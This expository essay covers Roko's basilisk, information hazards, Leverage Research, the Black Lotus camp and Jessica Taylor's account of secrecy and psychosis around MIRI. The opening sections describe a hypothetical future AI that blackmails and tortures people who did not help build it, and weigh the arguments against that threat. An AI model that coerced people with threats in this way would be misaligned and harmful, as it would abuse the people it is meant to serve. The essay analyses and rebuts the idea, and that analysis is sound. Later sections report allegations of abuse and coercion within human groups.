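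If Bob follows causal decision theory, the threat fails because Alice can see from his program that he won't waste resources punishing a choice she has already made. But if Bob reasons as Yudkowsky proposed, he may treat her prediction and his later decision as the same choice, and punish her because a policy of punishing made her likely to pay. Alice is vulnerable only because she can predict him, which is why Roko thought the AI would especially target people who had considered his argument.

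### Why the threat would not work

The simplest objection is that once the AI exists, torturing people uses up resources and cannot make it exist any sooner. This is enough for anyone who accepts causal decision theory. In comments from 2014 that LessWrong reprints, Yudkowsky pointed out that people who reject the theory need a further answer. An agent that can follow through on a promise after it has stopped being useful can do the same with a threat.

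Yudkowsky also argued that the AI would do better to bluff. If people believed the threat, it would get everything it wanted without torturing anyone. It would have a reason to carry out the punishment only if people understood its reasoning well enough to detect a bluff. Alice can detect Bob's bluff because she has his program, but nobody has the program of a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves a target even if they tried.

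People can also refuse to give in. Suppose that each person who gives in is worth 100 units to the AI and each punishment costs it 1 unit. If a proportion *p* of people give in and it punishes everyone else, its average gain per person is:

100*p* − (1 − *p*)

This is positive once about one person in a hundred gives in. But the AI in Roko's argument predicts each person separately, so those who give in don't make it worthwhile to threaten the rest. For someone it expects to refuse, *p* is 0, and the threat can only lose it 1 unit. Yudkowsky gave this reply on the day he deleted the post, writing that people should accept all mutually beneficial bargains of this kind and ignore all blackmail.

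He later gave an example of how to resist unfair demands without refusing every time. Suppose two people are dividing ten dollars, and one demands six and threatens to leave both with nothing. The other thinks five is fair, so agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. Demanding six then brings in slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars on average, which is worse than asking for five. According to LessWrong's page, nobody has proved what an ideal agent should do about blackmail in general. Ziz LaSota later gave a far more drastic answer to that question.

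Rival AIs create another problem for the argument. Anyone who can imagine an AI that tortures people for failing to help it can also imagine one that tortures people for helping its rival. If the first has probability *p*₁, the second has probability *p*₂, and the torture is equally bad in both cases, with badness *T*, then helping the first AI reduces the expected harm by:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *T*

If we have no reason to think either AI is more likely, this is zero. The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, since a different god might punish the people who took the bet. According to RationalWiki, Roko accepted the objection in 2020. A believer could reply that *T* is so large that even a tiny difference between the probabilities would matter, but that difference could just as easily be negative, in which case helping would be the mistake.

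Yudkowsky also denied that a friendly AI would behave like this, because torture and blackmail go against what people value. If a design had this flaw, he wrote, he would build a different AI. This may be the most practical answer, because the threat gives developers a strong reason not to build the AI that would carry it out.

### The deletion and the later explanation

Yudkowsky's first reply suggested that he thought the argument could be harmful. He called Roko an idiot and wrote, partly in capital letters, that thinking in enough detail about superintelligences that might blackmail people was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out their threats. He said he was banning the post to prevent nightmares and to avoid giving them that motive. But he also doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them this way knew enough for it to matter.

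Yudkowsky claimed in his deletion notice that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He considered this reason enough to remove it, even if everything in it was false.

Moderators kept removing discussion of the subject. One frustrated user responded with blackmail, threatening to email right-wing bloggers whenever a post disappeared. The user hoped the emails would provoke harmful regulation and so make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. Yudkowsky followed his own advice not to give in.

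In 2014 Yudkowsky said that he had never believed Roko's version. He had been shocked that Roko would immediately publish an idea he thought would get people tortured. He also feared that somebody might repair the argument and saw no benefit in exposing readers to it. He admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish, and RationalWiki quotes him calling the deletion "a huge mistake".

This explanation fits most of what he wrote in 2010, including his doubt that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote then that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things". Outsiders therefore had grounds to conclude that he took the danger seriously, but they were wrong to assume that LessWrong's users generally agreed with Roko. Most of the people who commented on Roko's post had rejected his argument.

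### How many readers were distressed

Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares about a punishing AI. Roko later left LessWrong and wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the basilisk. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article partly because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help. Some knew the idea was silly but could not stop worrying about it.

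These reports are evidence that the idea upset a few people, some of them badly, but not that it caused panic across the community. A newspaper later repeated a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. The rumour seems to have been a garbled account of the nightmares.

The best figures on anxiety about the basilisk come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers and former readers. Of the 1,606 people who answered whether it had made them anxious, 142 said yes, and another 189 said yes, but only because they worried about everything. Together they make up about 21 per cent, though even a moment's unease counted. Of the 1,518 people who said how long they had worried, 93 had done so for a day or more at a stretch and 13 for a month or more. People with anxiety disorders were more likely to have worried.

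Only 75 of 1,469 respondents, about 5 per cent, thought Roko's argument was correct. Another 23 per cent thought it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. The respondents chose to take part, and people who were still frightened might have avoided the questions, so the true figures could be higher. The 13 people who worried for a month or more are a very small share of the readership, but the worry was still a serious matter for them.

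The Alignment Forum's page on criticisms of the movement says that, to be vulnerable to the basilisk, readers needed ideas found almost only on LessWrong. Someone who had never thought that a simulation of them could be them, or that a prediction could be a kind of bargain, would have had little to fear. This gives some support to critics who think that taking ideas seriously can harm people.

### Information hazards

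Yudkowsky defended the deletion as a response to a possible information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is an example. A general idea can also be hazardous, as when scientists learn that a fission bomb is possible and work out the details themselves. Even drawing attention to published information can be dangerous if it shows an enemy which weapon to pursue.

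Bostrom also observed that some knowledge endangers the person who has it. Blackmail works only if the victim knows about the threat, so a victim may be safer not knowing. Roko's argument has the same structure, except that the victim also has to imagine the blackmailer.

The basilisk is probably not an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, which excludes harm from false information. If Roko's argument is wrong, its readers were frightened by a mistake. The distinction matters because the best way to help people frightened by a mistake is usually to explain clearly what is wrong with it. *What are information hazards?*, a later guide to the concept, warns that people often misuse the term.

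The ban made such explanations harder to find, because Yudkowsky deleted detailed refutations in the comments along with the post, and moderators removed many later discussions that also contained them. RationalWiki was the main source on the subject for several years. In the 2016 survey, 314 people said they had first read the argument there, almost as many as the 323 who had read it in Roko's post.

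Bostrom had warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. When the webcomic xkcd joked about the basilisk in November 2014, a user in the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd* argued that Yudkowsky could hardly complain about people learning of it from RationalWiki when he had stopped them from learning about it on LessWrong.

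### A secret whose reason is also secret

Yudkowsky thought that experts on a dangerous idea should not discuss it, even to explain why it fails, because somebody might find a way around the objection. He said in 2014 that he knew of other obstacles to the basilisk and was keeping them to himself. This policy prevents outsiders from checking whether a secret is worth keeping, because a moderator who has found a real danger, one who is mistaken and one who wants to avoid embarrassment would all delete the post and refuse to say why.

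Banning discussion of an argument makes it harder to correct mistakes, which is what critics fear when a community relies on its own experts. A government can show its secrets to a judge or a committee of legislators, but LessWrong's readers had to trust the person who had imposed the ban. The moderators could have asked a few independent people to read the post and report whether the ban was reasonable, without repeating the argument in public. MIRI's later secrecy about its research raised a similar problem.

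There is still a good case for deleting the post. We don't usually ask for proof that an idea is dangerous before we decline to pass it on. If an idea has upset several people and seems to have no use, a small chance of serious harm is reason enough not to spread it. Yudkowsky compared posting it to the crime in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which people spray-paint a mind-destroying image on walls. It would be reasonable to remove such an image without testing it first.

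But Roko's post had a possible use, because it pointed out what he thought was a flaw in CEV. Deleting it therefore also removed a criticism of Yudkowsky's own work. Yudkowsky regarded this criticism as a red herring, and he may well have been right, but readers could not judge that without seeing the post. Prudence could justify taking the post down at first. It is much harder to justify deleting the replies for five years, when anyone worried enough to search for the basilisk could find the argument more easily than the answers to it.

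## Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Some of the most serious reports of coercion near the rationalist community concern groups that were not organised around s-risks or friendly AI. Leverage Research, a nonprofit in Oakland, California, hoped to improve the world by first improving its own staff. Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. If people in these groups suffered the same kinds of harm as people in groups preoccupied with AI, ideas about AI cannot fully explain that harm.

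Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, published in July 2026, is a detailed history that professional fact-checkers reviewed. She discloses in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* that one of her main sources is a close friend, and that she once worked briefly with Leverage's founder on a plan to help former staff tell their stories. She also had spiritual experiences that she thought resembled theirs. She is therefore a better guide to what people at Leverage did and believed than to whether their beliefs were true.

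### A plan to improve the world

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011. He had drawn his life plan as a diagram of about ten boxes, beginning with "Answer all philosophical questions" and ending with "Improve the world as much as possible". He told funders that the main obstacle to solving the world's worst problems was ignorance of human behaviour, rather than a lack of money or technology. Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, gave $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel gave several hundred thousand dollars. According to LessWrong's *Leverage Research*, the project involved almost 45 people in several linked organisations at its peak.

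Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, recalls telling recruits that they could work on ageing, factory farming or making AI go well for humanity. He says Leverage attracted people who did not trust existing institutions and wanted to build something better. Most of them spent much of their time studying themselves. They wanted to know why a few people, such as Elon Musk, achieve so much, and to train themselves to do the same. A commenter who had visited for a couple of months in 2014 wrote in the LessWrong thread *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* that the plan was to become people like Musk and "take over the world", and that staff worked about 80 hours a week.

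In 2017 Anders promised Thiel that within three years Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at some discipline.

### Connection Theory, charting and belief reporting

Anders thought that academic psychology was not yet a real science, and he drafted Connection Theory while studying for a doctorate in philosophy. It holds that people have certain basic goals and that everything they do is an attempt to reach them. If someone keeps doing something harmful, some chain of beliefs must make it seem useful, and changing one of those beliefs should change the behaviour.

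"Charting" meant drawing this chain as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Freeman tried it because he felt uneasy walking past strangers. He and a colleague traced the feeling to his beliefs about how society decides that some people are creepy, and discussed those beliefs until he felt they had changed. He remembers a wave of relaxation, and he was less anxious in public afterwards.

In "belief reporting", a person firmly intended to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Brennan gives the example of someone who reports that they don't love their partner and ends the relationship, when they were only irritated that day. The statement may be sincere, but the method treats a passing mood as a fixed part of the mind.

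A critical post mentioned people who said that a lot of charting had left them with lasting dissociation. Leverage Research replied that belief reporting and basic charting were "generally safe" and promised to warn the public of possible dangers. The techniques could be generally safe when someone spends an hour on one bad habit, but not when someone is charted by colleagues for years.

Tyler Alterman, who had worked in psychology laboratories, joined Leverage after losing faith in the field because so many published findings could not be replicated. Anders gave him an unusual argument for trusting Leverage's results. He asked Alterman to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then doing it again with a second pill, and asked whether he would need a controlled trial to believe the pills worked. Alterman and others decided to look for effects so large that they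 would not need formal experiments.

The argument works for levitation because people never float without a cause. But anxiety often fades without treatment, and someone who has spent hours with a trusted colleague expects to feel better. A control group would help separate these causes from the effect of charting, even if the change were large. Leverage's staff had a good reason to distrust published psychology, but they gave up control groups, one of the main tools for finding such mistakes, when they could have used them more carefully. This is strong evidence for the critics' claim that distrust of institutions can make a group worse at noticing its own errors.

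### Living and working together

Most of the staff lived and worked in or near a four-storey apartment building in Oakland. Emily Crotteau, who joined in 2015, remembers the early period as idyllic. People put on plays, sang sea shanties and started whatever projects they liked. They also watched films about how cults form, hoping to avoid becoming one.

Leverage provided meals and transport and handled some people's post. Colleagues dated one another and acted as one another's therapists. Some foreign employees' visas depended on their jobs. Anders had relationships with employees, and Laurenson reports that many staff thought his romantic choices affected who received money and support. Anyone who fell out with the group could therefore lose their work, home and friends at once. Brennan found that some people who left felt helpless outside the group.

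The most intense work took place in debugging sessions, where people searched their own minds, or a colleague's, for beliefs and habits to fix. Some sessions lasted six hours and others ten. By 2016 a recruiter was warning candidates that the techniques seemed to cause shaking, severe depression and paranoia. One new arrival heard screaming and hysterical crying through the walls, and colleagues told him this was normal. The recruiter's warning gave candidates some chance to decline, but it also made distress easier to dismiss once they had joined.

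Brennan's interviewees did not put the blame on one person. In the worst groups, a trainer who had spent six hours wearing somebody down might be awake that night with panic attacks from her own sessions. When a session caused a crisis, Leverage looked after the person, which was kind but made them even more dependent on Leverage.

Secrecy made these problems harder to correct. Research groups did not tell one another what they were doing, so healthier groups could not see what was going wrong elsewhere, and troubled groups began to suspect sabotage. Leverage seldom dismissed anyone, and instead moved people who were being harmed, or were harming others, to a different group. Outsiders knew even less. An anonymous post, *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, aimed to gather facts that people close to Leverage took for granted but nobody had published in one place.

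### How the talk of demons began

Starting in 2015, one of Leverage's funders introduced its staff to energy healing and later to bodywork, a kind of therapeutic touch. Staff combined bodywork with charting. One person asked questions while another touched the subject and tried to sense what the subject was thinking. Sometimes two people reported similar mental images. Staff began to suspect that thoughts and feelings could pass between minds, perhaps through facial expressions too slight to notice.

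"Demon" was at first a metaphor for a mental process that one person could pick up from another. Brennan reports that many researchers gradually came to believe the occult was a real way to influence the unconscious mind, though others never did.

On 4 July 2018 Crotteau called a meeting about the dangers of bodywork. Colleagues reported panic attacks, temporary paralysis and rashes, and she recommended slowing down. She says Anders rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders says he believed she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. Laurenson points out that bodywork impressed funders quickly, so slowing down could have cost Leverage money.

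Some of Freeman's colleagues thought they could read information from people at a distance. He suggested testing this by asking them whether someone was behind a wall. They brought him examples they considered proof, but he could always think of an ordinary way for them to have got the information. He still thinks they were studying something real and would have made sense of it with more time.

In late 2018 some staff came to believe that harmful "intention objects" were spreading through the building like germs. Former staff call this period the Intention War. It lasted several months and was winding down by early 2019. Members of one group told Tee Barnett that he was infecting them and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He could not prove them wrong, because they said he might carry an object without sensing it. He refused and left the group. According to Brennan, people had to work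 around one another's beliefs about demons even to decide whose turn it was to buy groceries, and rival factions fought with occult rituals.

On 30 June 2019 Anders gathered everyone in front of a wall of staff photographs that showed who worked with whom. He told them the project no longer worked and, in tears, took the photographs down. Most of the staff left, and the few who stayed moved on to studying the early stages of scientific fields.

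### Zoe Curzi's account and the replies

Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, described her time at Leverage in a Medium essay, *My Experience with Leverage Research*, which the EA Forum dates to 13 October 2021. Laurenson quotes her account of "many months of near constant terror at being mentally invaded". For months she prayed for hours most nights to get rid of demons she thought she had caught from colleagues. She wrote that this sounded insane because it was, but that the effects on her were real. She recognised many of her symptoms in a list of after-effects of leaving a cult.

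Curzi's former colleagues generally supported her decision to speak, though many disputed what she said about other people. Some admitted to using the word "séance" but thought she had misrepresented the activity. Curzi also believed that at least one person had suffered a "psychic break". Laurenson spoke to the person Curzi probably meant, who denied it, and to that person's manager, who had noticed nothing wrong. Cathleen, who had run Leverage's operations, defended the research in her own long essay, arguing that anyone who explores the mind in depth is likely to find very strange things.

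Leverage then held an inquiry, led by a board member of one of its sister organisations. The inquiry contacted 45 current and former members and interviewed 15, almost all of whom described their time as positive overall, though most also mentioned very difficult periods. The inquiry concluded that between three and five of about 43 members, or 7 to 12 per cent, may have had very negative experiences overall, mainly between 2017 and 2019.

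The inquiry is useful evidence that many people were glad they had joined. It is a weak estimate of how many were harmed, because two-thirds of the members gave no interview, and those with the worst memories had the most reason to avoid an inquiry run by Leverage's associates. The average also hides differences between groups. If most of the harm happened in the psychology groups, a higher proportion of their members were harmed. Crotteau, who took part in the inquiry, thought it had whitewashed what happened. She and another former member of the psychology team say in Laurenson's article that they have still not fully recovered.

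### Why some groups did better

Interviewees told Brennan that groups with practical goals were usually healthier. The clearest example is the team that developed the cryptocurrency Reserve, which Freeman still runs. Even inside Leverage, groups that spent ten hours at a time debugging one another had a reputation for being more like cults.

A cryptocurrency team regularly discovers that it is wrong about something, because it has to write software that works and deal with people who have never heard of Connection Theory, whereas a group that studies its own members' minds can explain any result. The more secure and sceptical people may also have chosen practical work. Either way, Freeman's team hoped to earn money for the wider project and so shared its ambition to improve the world, which suggests that this ambition was evidently not enough to make a group abusive.

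### How much depended on saving the world

Friendly AI played a small part at Leverage. Recruits could in principle work on AI, and their training covered which claims about it to take seriously. But most of the staff decided early on that AI research could not be done safely, and they left it alone. Connection Theory, the debugging sessions, the shared building and the talk of demons could all have developed in much the same way without friendly AI.

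The wider hope of saving the world mattered more. Brennan writes that Leverage's researchers felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived, and that small events in their lives seemed to affect the fate of humanity. This helps to explain why they worked so hard and put up with so much, but they had other reasons too. Crotteau stayed in 2018 because she expected things to get worse and would not abandon her colleagues, and others told Laurenson that they took psychological risks partly out of loyalty to their friends. People who depended on Leverage for a home or a visa would have found it hard to leave even if its purpose had been more modest.

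### Black Lotus and Brent Dill

Black Lotus depended more on one man, its leader Brent Dill. He drew on *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game about people who can reshape reality, for ideas that were supposed to free members from social convention. Because he was thought to understand these ideas best, he had a great deal of control over the other members. Brennan calls him an alleged rapist and mentions an interviewee's account of sexual boundary violations and of people being coerced into taking drugs, but reports no criminal charge.

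defenderofthebasic, in *Brent Dill*, rejects the allegations as a "made up story". This writer works with Dill and relies on having met him and observed his behaviour in a different community, which says little about what happened at Black Lotus. Critics have also accused CFAR's leaders of tolerating abuse by Dill. According to a commenter in *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, CFAR's public position is that its leaders did not know about it, acted quickly once they did, and should have realised sooner.

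Brennan's interviewees described two ideas that kept people attached to Dill. One was a consequentialist argument. Dill persuaded some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he recovered from depression, so helping him recover was worth any amount of their time, money or emotional energy. The argument was also used to press for sex.

The argument has the same form as the case for reducing existential risk. Suppose that Dill's recovery would be worth a million units of good to the world, and that one member's help makes it more likely by one in a thousand. The help is then worth:

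1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 units

Any sacrifice seems justified if the member loses less than 1,000 units. If Dill is ten times more gifted, the limit rises to 10,000. Nobody could check either number. Because the depression explained his failure to achieve anything, that failure did not count against him and could even seem to show that he needed more help.

The other idea was that everyone is selfish and hides it, even from themselves. Dill taught that men mostly act to get sex and women to get resources for their children. He would look for the selfish motive behind outsiders' choices, and point out or invent ways in which popular outsiders exploited others. One interviewee considered this teaching the worst harm Black Lotus did, worse than the sexual violations or the drugs, and took a long time to trust people again.

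The two ideas are hard to reconcile, because if everyone is secretly selfish, people should also doubt Dill's reasons for asking for help. But Dill directed the suspicion at outsiders. A member who believed him had little reason to ask a friend outside the group for advice, because the friend would have hidden motives too.

Dill also had a way of handling complaints from inside the camp. When a follower objected to something he had done, he would ask several others what they thought. If three said he was wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the person who had complained. Suppose that each follower had only a one-in-four chance of siding with him, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one supporter among four would be:

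1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 0.68

He could therefore usually find someone to defend him, even if most people thought he was wrong. The person who had complained would hear from that supporter and might never learn about the other three.

Some members also gained a lot from the camp. One had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of construction. He worked sixteen-hour days leading about a dozen people, and did it well. Another still cherishes the times when Dill was away, and Brennan thinks Black Lotus would have been fine without Dill. Building a camp in a desert is very practical work, so practical work does not protect people from a leader they feel unable to refuse.

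Brennan mentions neither friendly AI nor s-risks in explaining what bound members to Dill. The only connection to the wider world was the claim that it would benefit from his genius. Without that claim, members would have had one less reason to put his recovery before their own needs, but the suspicion of outsiders, his authority over the camp's ideas and his way of dealing with complaints would have remained. Even the claim about his genius did not depend on a theory about the future, since people often make large sacrifices for a talented friend or partner who promises to do great things after recovering.

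## Accounts of work at MIRI and CFAR

Most of Leverage's staff did not work on AI, so we cannot tell from their troubles whether thinking about s-risks does harm. Jessica Taylor's experience is better evidence, because thinking about AI was her job. She was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and became psychotic a few months after she left. Her account is the most direct testimony that reasoning about s-risks has hurt someone.

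Taylor gave her account in two long LessWrong posts. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021), she wrote that Zoe Curzi's essay about Leverage had made it easier for her to speak. She claimed that most of what people considered bad at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. In *Occupational Infohazards* (December 2021), she tried to explain what had caused her psychosis.

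Taylor criticises MIRI severely but does not seem bitter. She had turned down a better-paid job at Google because she thought AI alignment was more important, and she did some of her best research at MIRI. She wrote that she did not regret going there, and that ordinary companies often harm their employees' mental health too. She is therefore less likely to have exaggerated out of resentment, though she could still misremember a very confusing year.

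### From AI strategy to a delusion

MIRI expected Taylor to think about AI strategy, including outcomes that were unlikely but bad enough to affect decisions. One such outcome was an AI torturing astronomical numbers of people. She had talked with a friend about anti-friendly AI, which would pursue the opposite of human values, and knew Yudkowsky's proposal for preventing it. She had also read a post with an argument for giving suffering extra weight, in which readers imagine being surrounded by lava that cannot destroy their bodies.

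Taylor imagined being the person who would build such an AI, which may help if the worst danger is that someone will. She was also taking on more responsibility for the outcome. She kept noticing reasons why other people would not solve the alignment problem, and concluded that it was uniquely her job. But anyone with that much power to help could presumably do as much harm, and she began to worry that if there was any evil in her at all, she might one day choose, on a whim, to let everything be destroyed.

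Early in 2017, people in Taylor's circle came to believe that human-level AI might be only five to fifteen years away, and MIRI became much more secretive. People argued that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in general terms. When she wanted to publish an estimate of when AI would arrive, they discouraged her because a serious discussion among rationalists might make it arrive sooner. She spent more than a year treating a blog post as something that could end the world. She then came to believe she could destroy everything with subtle movements of her mind, and asked whether anyone should be surprised by this.

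Taylor left MIRI in June 2017. That autumn, after a psychedelic trip and three nights without sleep, she became psychotic. She thought she might have started a third world war and that she was in a hell of her own making. For several days she was afraid to move in case she harmed the people around her. She spent a week or two in a psychiatric hospital and then had months of severe depression.

Taylor wrote that the main problem was having to think about such ideas while being unable, most of the time, to talk about them. MIRI's leaders suggested that she ask Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, how to cope psychologically with keeping secrets. Taylor did not trust Salamon enough to do this, and thought the offer amounted to teaching her to "shut up better".

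A MIRI employee who had not overlapped with Taylor there objected that MIRI's secrecy might have become part of her psychosis only because it was around her as she became psychotic. Delusions take their material from a person's life, so a soldier might fear spies. Taylor's account is good evidence that her work shaped what she was afraid of, but much weaker evidence that she would have stayed well in another job. The drugs and the lack of sleep could have contributed to her psychosis regardless of what she believed about AI.

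Taylor listed other influences. She had been reading a psychotherapist's book about evil, and her friends often talked about people who do the wrong thing because it is wrong. She also found one chapter of Scott Alexander's novel *Unsong* especially disturbing. In the novel, a hero commits as much evil as he can so that he can go to hell and destroy it. She encountered most of these influences through the rationalist community, but MIRI did not assign them.

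Asked how many intellectually curious graduate students would suffer in the same way if they worked in that environment, Taylor guessed 30 per cent, but said it was hard to estimate. She thought her own tendency to worry about doing wrong had probably made her more vulnerable. Another reader suggested that MIRI survey its staff anonymously, which would have been a much better way to find out, since Taylor and the colleagues who disagreed with her could describe only their own experience.

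### What her managers had asked for

Taylor wrote that thinking about extreme AI torture was part of her job. When a reader of *Occupational Infohazards* asked whether anybody at MIRI had told her to picture such scenarios in detail, she said no. She added that nobody had specifically suggested she imagine herself creating the worst possible AI. She had inferred from the research and discussions around her that this would be useful.

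The reader thought most researchers could treat the subject as a very large negative number. Arguments for s-risks usually treat it this way, and a person can do the arithmetic without imagining any particular victim. But the argument works only if the number stands for something terrible, and people who take ideas seriously will sometimes ask what that would be like. MIRI could therefore have put real pressure on researchers without giving an order, though the pressure would have varied a lot between them.

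Nate Soares, who had been Taylor's boss, replied at length after asking whether she minded. He found many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and warned that his own memory might be wrong. He did think that people working on AI had an extreme ability to affect the future, but that each had only a small chance of gaining great power, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had a better chance than those at MIRI. He had never expected MIRI's researchers to cause astronomical harm by default.

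He also said he had mentioned "hellscapes" only rarely and in passing, usually after someone else brought up fates worse than death. His standard answer was that near misses were implausible. Human values are such a small target that a civilisation able to aim an AI near them could probably hit them exactly, just as an archer who could hit a quarter on the far side of the moon could also hit a dime.

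Taylor remembered Soares drawing a graph of this. It showed the value of the future as about zero if alignment was poor, below zero if it was good but not excellent, and above zero only if it was excellent. Both memories may be accurate, since Soares could have drawn the dip and still thought that outcome very unlikely. Someone already frightened of hell might easily remember the graph better than the reassurance.

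Their most important disagreement concerns a conversation about how to build human-level AI. Taylor recalled Soares telling her that the necessary pieces probably already existed and only had to be put together. She said he wouldn't explain further because doing so would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself. She took this to mean he already had a design. She compared it to a machine-learning course in which the final project is to invent human-level AI and asking for hints counts as cheating.

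Soares thought she had misunderstood. As he remembered it, she had been confident that AI was a long way off, and he had answered in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights had already been published. He also advised researchers to try every six months or so to outline a program for a friendly AI, ignoring limits on computing power, so they could see where they got stuck. He said he had never had a working design or believed that she could produce one, and he apologised for the miscommunication.

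Taylor added Soares's version to her post but still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time. Nobody recorded the conversation, and both were describing it about four years later. Both say he raised the possibility that the insights already existed. Her claim that he seemed to have a secret design is an inference, and his denial is a good reason not to treat it as fact. The inference may still explain why she was frightened, since she acted on what she thought he meant.

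Some of Taylor's other claims were hearsay. She originally wrote that Soares had complained that Michael Vassar, a critic of MIRI, was distracting his employees. Soares recalled a different case, when he asked a researcher whether they wanted rescuing from a talkative visitor. Taylor then explained that she had heard the story secondhand, perhaps from Vassar. She had also heard only secondhand that CFAR mixed arguments about staff conflicts with debugging sessions like those at Leverage.

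One reader said that Taylor had twice misdescribed their comments, and now assumed that any summary she gave of someone else's words was more likely wrong than right. That seems too harsh as a general rule, because Soares confirmed the outline of several events. But it is sensible to trust what Taylor says she felt and did more than what she says other people meant. She corrected both posts in many places when people objected, which makes them more reliable than they were at first.

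### Secrecy that nobody could check

Taylor's criticism of MIRI's secrecy does not depend on why she became ill. MIRI asked a great deal of its staff and donors, and justified this by claiming that its work might have an enormous effect on the future. It withheld the evidence they needed to judge the work because that evidence was supposedly dangerous, and it also withheld the evidence of the danger. She compared this to a black hole that drew in money and information but never let out a good enough reason for its existence. Staff and donors had to rely on the personal authority of MIRI's leaders.

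An invented example shows why this is a problem even if the leaders are honest. Suppose a donor thinks a research programme has a 20 per cent chance of working. If the programme publishes its results, it has a 60 per cent chance of producing an impressive paper within a year if it is working, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, an impressive paper raises the donor's estimate to:

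(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

If no such paper appears, the estimate falls to 10 per cent. But if the programme keeps all its results secret, the donor sees nothing in either case, and the estimate stays at 20 per cent however long the research goes on.

Soares argued for keeping some research private because work on making AI safe sometimes overlaps with work on making it more powerful, so a discovery about alignment might also help a careless developer. Everyone would share the risk, and nobody could make the discovery secret again. He therefore thought researchers should have a strong default against publicising insights that would make AI more capable.

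Taylor replied that MIRI had encouraged her to think carefully about the harm publishing might do, but not about the good it might do or the harm secrecy might cause. If safety researchers cannot learn from one another while the rest of the field publishes freely, they are likely to fall behind. A friend of hers who had visited MIRI briefly thought it cared less about getting a friendly AI built than about not being responsible for an unfriendly one. That was one visitor's impression, but people who believe a mistake could kill everyone do face that temptation.

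The two also remembered the policy itself differently. According to Taylor, MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project would have to admit having one. They were to talk to Soares instead, and he would introduce people with similar projects. She remembered learning this at a meeting, objecting to it, and perhaps getting it changed.

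Soares recalled that the researchers themselves had wanted to do some private work and had argued endlessly about whether a project's results, its direction and even its list of participants should be confidential. He had told them to come to him if they had trouble, mainly so that they would get back to research. He wrote that only the default had changed and that anyone could still publish their own work with his full support. If he is right, nobody forced Taylor to keep her own results secret, but she could not find out what most of her colleagues had discovered.

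A friend told Taylor that stopping people from talking to each other was a standard tactic of abusive cults. One of her critics objected that cults keep their victims apart so that they won't discover they are all being mistreated, whereas MIRI had asked its staff to be discreet about research, not about how it treated them. Taylor answered that her research included decision theory, which was one way to discuss whether the secrecy made sense. That is a rather indirect way to complain about an employer, and the critic's argument seems stronger. Still, colleagues who feel they must be careful about discussing their work may also find it harder to say that the work is making them ill.

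People can sometimes prove that they know something without revealing it. Taylor gave the example of mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, who kept their methods secret but used them to win public contests. The critic replied that MIRI, given its fears, would never show off a design for human-level AI to win an argument. This is fair, but a few trusted outsiders could have reviewed less dangerous work in private and reported whether it was any good.

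Yudkowsky had been publishing his reasons for fearing AI since 2001, so anyone could assess the case for working on the problem, but MIRI's secrecy kept outsiders from judging whether it was making progress. In December 2020, MIRI admitted that its main research had failed. This does not prove that the secrecy was a mistake, because nobody could have known in 2017 how the work would turn out. But donors had paid for the research for about three years with little chance of finding out for themselves whether it was working.

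### The argument about Michael Vassar

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, commented that Taylor's first post had left out an important cause. She had been close to Vassar, who had run MIRI many years earlier and had since become a critic of it. Alexander alleged that Vassar and his friends tried to "jailbreak" people from conventional thinking through difficult conversations, distrust of MIRI and CFAR, and often psychedelic drugs. He thought this had caused several cases of psychosis.

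Taylor had mentioned at least three other people in the organisations' immediate social circle who had been in psychiatric hospitals. Alexander replied that most, and perhaps all, of the people who had become psychotic were involved with Vassar's circle or with the group around Ziz LaSota. He admitted that he did not have hard evidence for everything he said. He also wrote that Vassar had always been kind to him and that he believed Vassar did not cause psychosis on purpose.

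Alexander's comment changed how people saw Taylor's post. The post's LessWrong score was above 200 before he replied. By the time she wrote *Occupational Infohazards*, it had fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. Yudkowsky said that leaving out Vassar was a large oversight. When the second post appeared, LessWrong's staff tried letting readers vote separately on whether a comment was worthwhile and whether they agreed with it. They hoped this would help because such discussions tended to go badly.

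Alexander later spoke to Vassar, who disputed his account, and added an update to his comment that was considerably weaker than the original accusation. They agreed that a group of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, and that Vassar had influenced some of the people there, though he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unintentionally come up with ideas that others then spread. Vassar denied this, and the two were still trying to work out the details.

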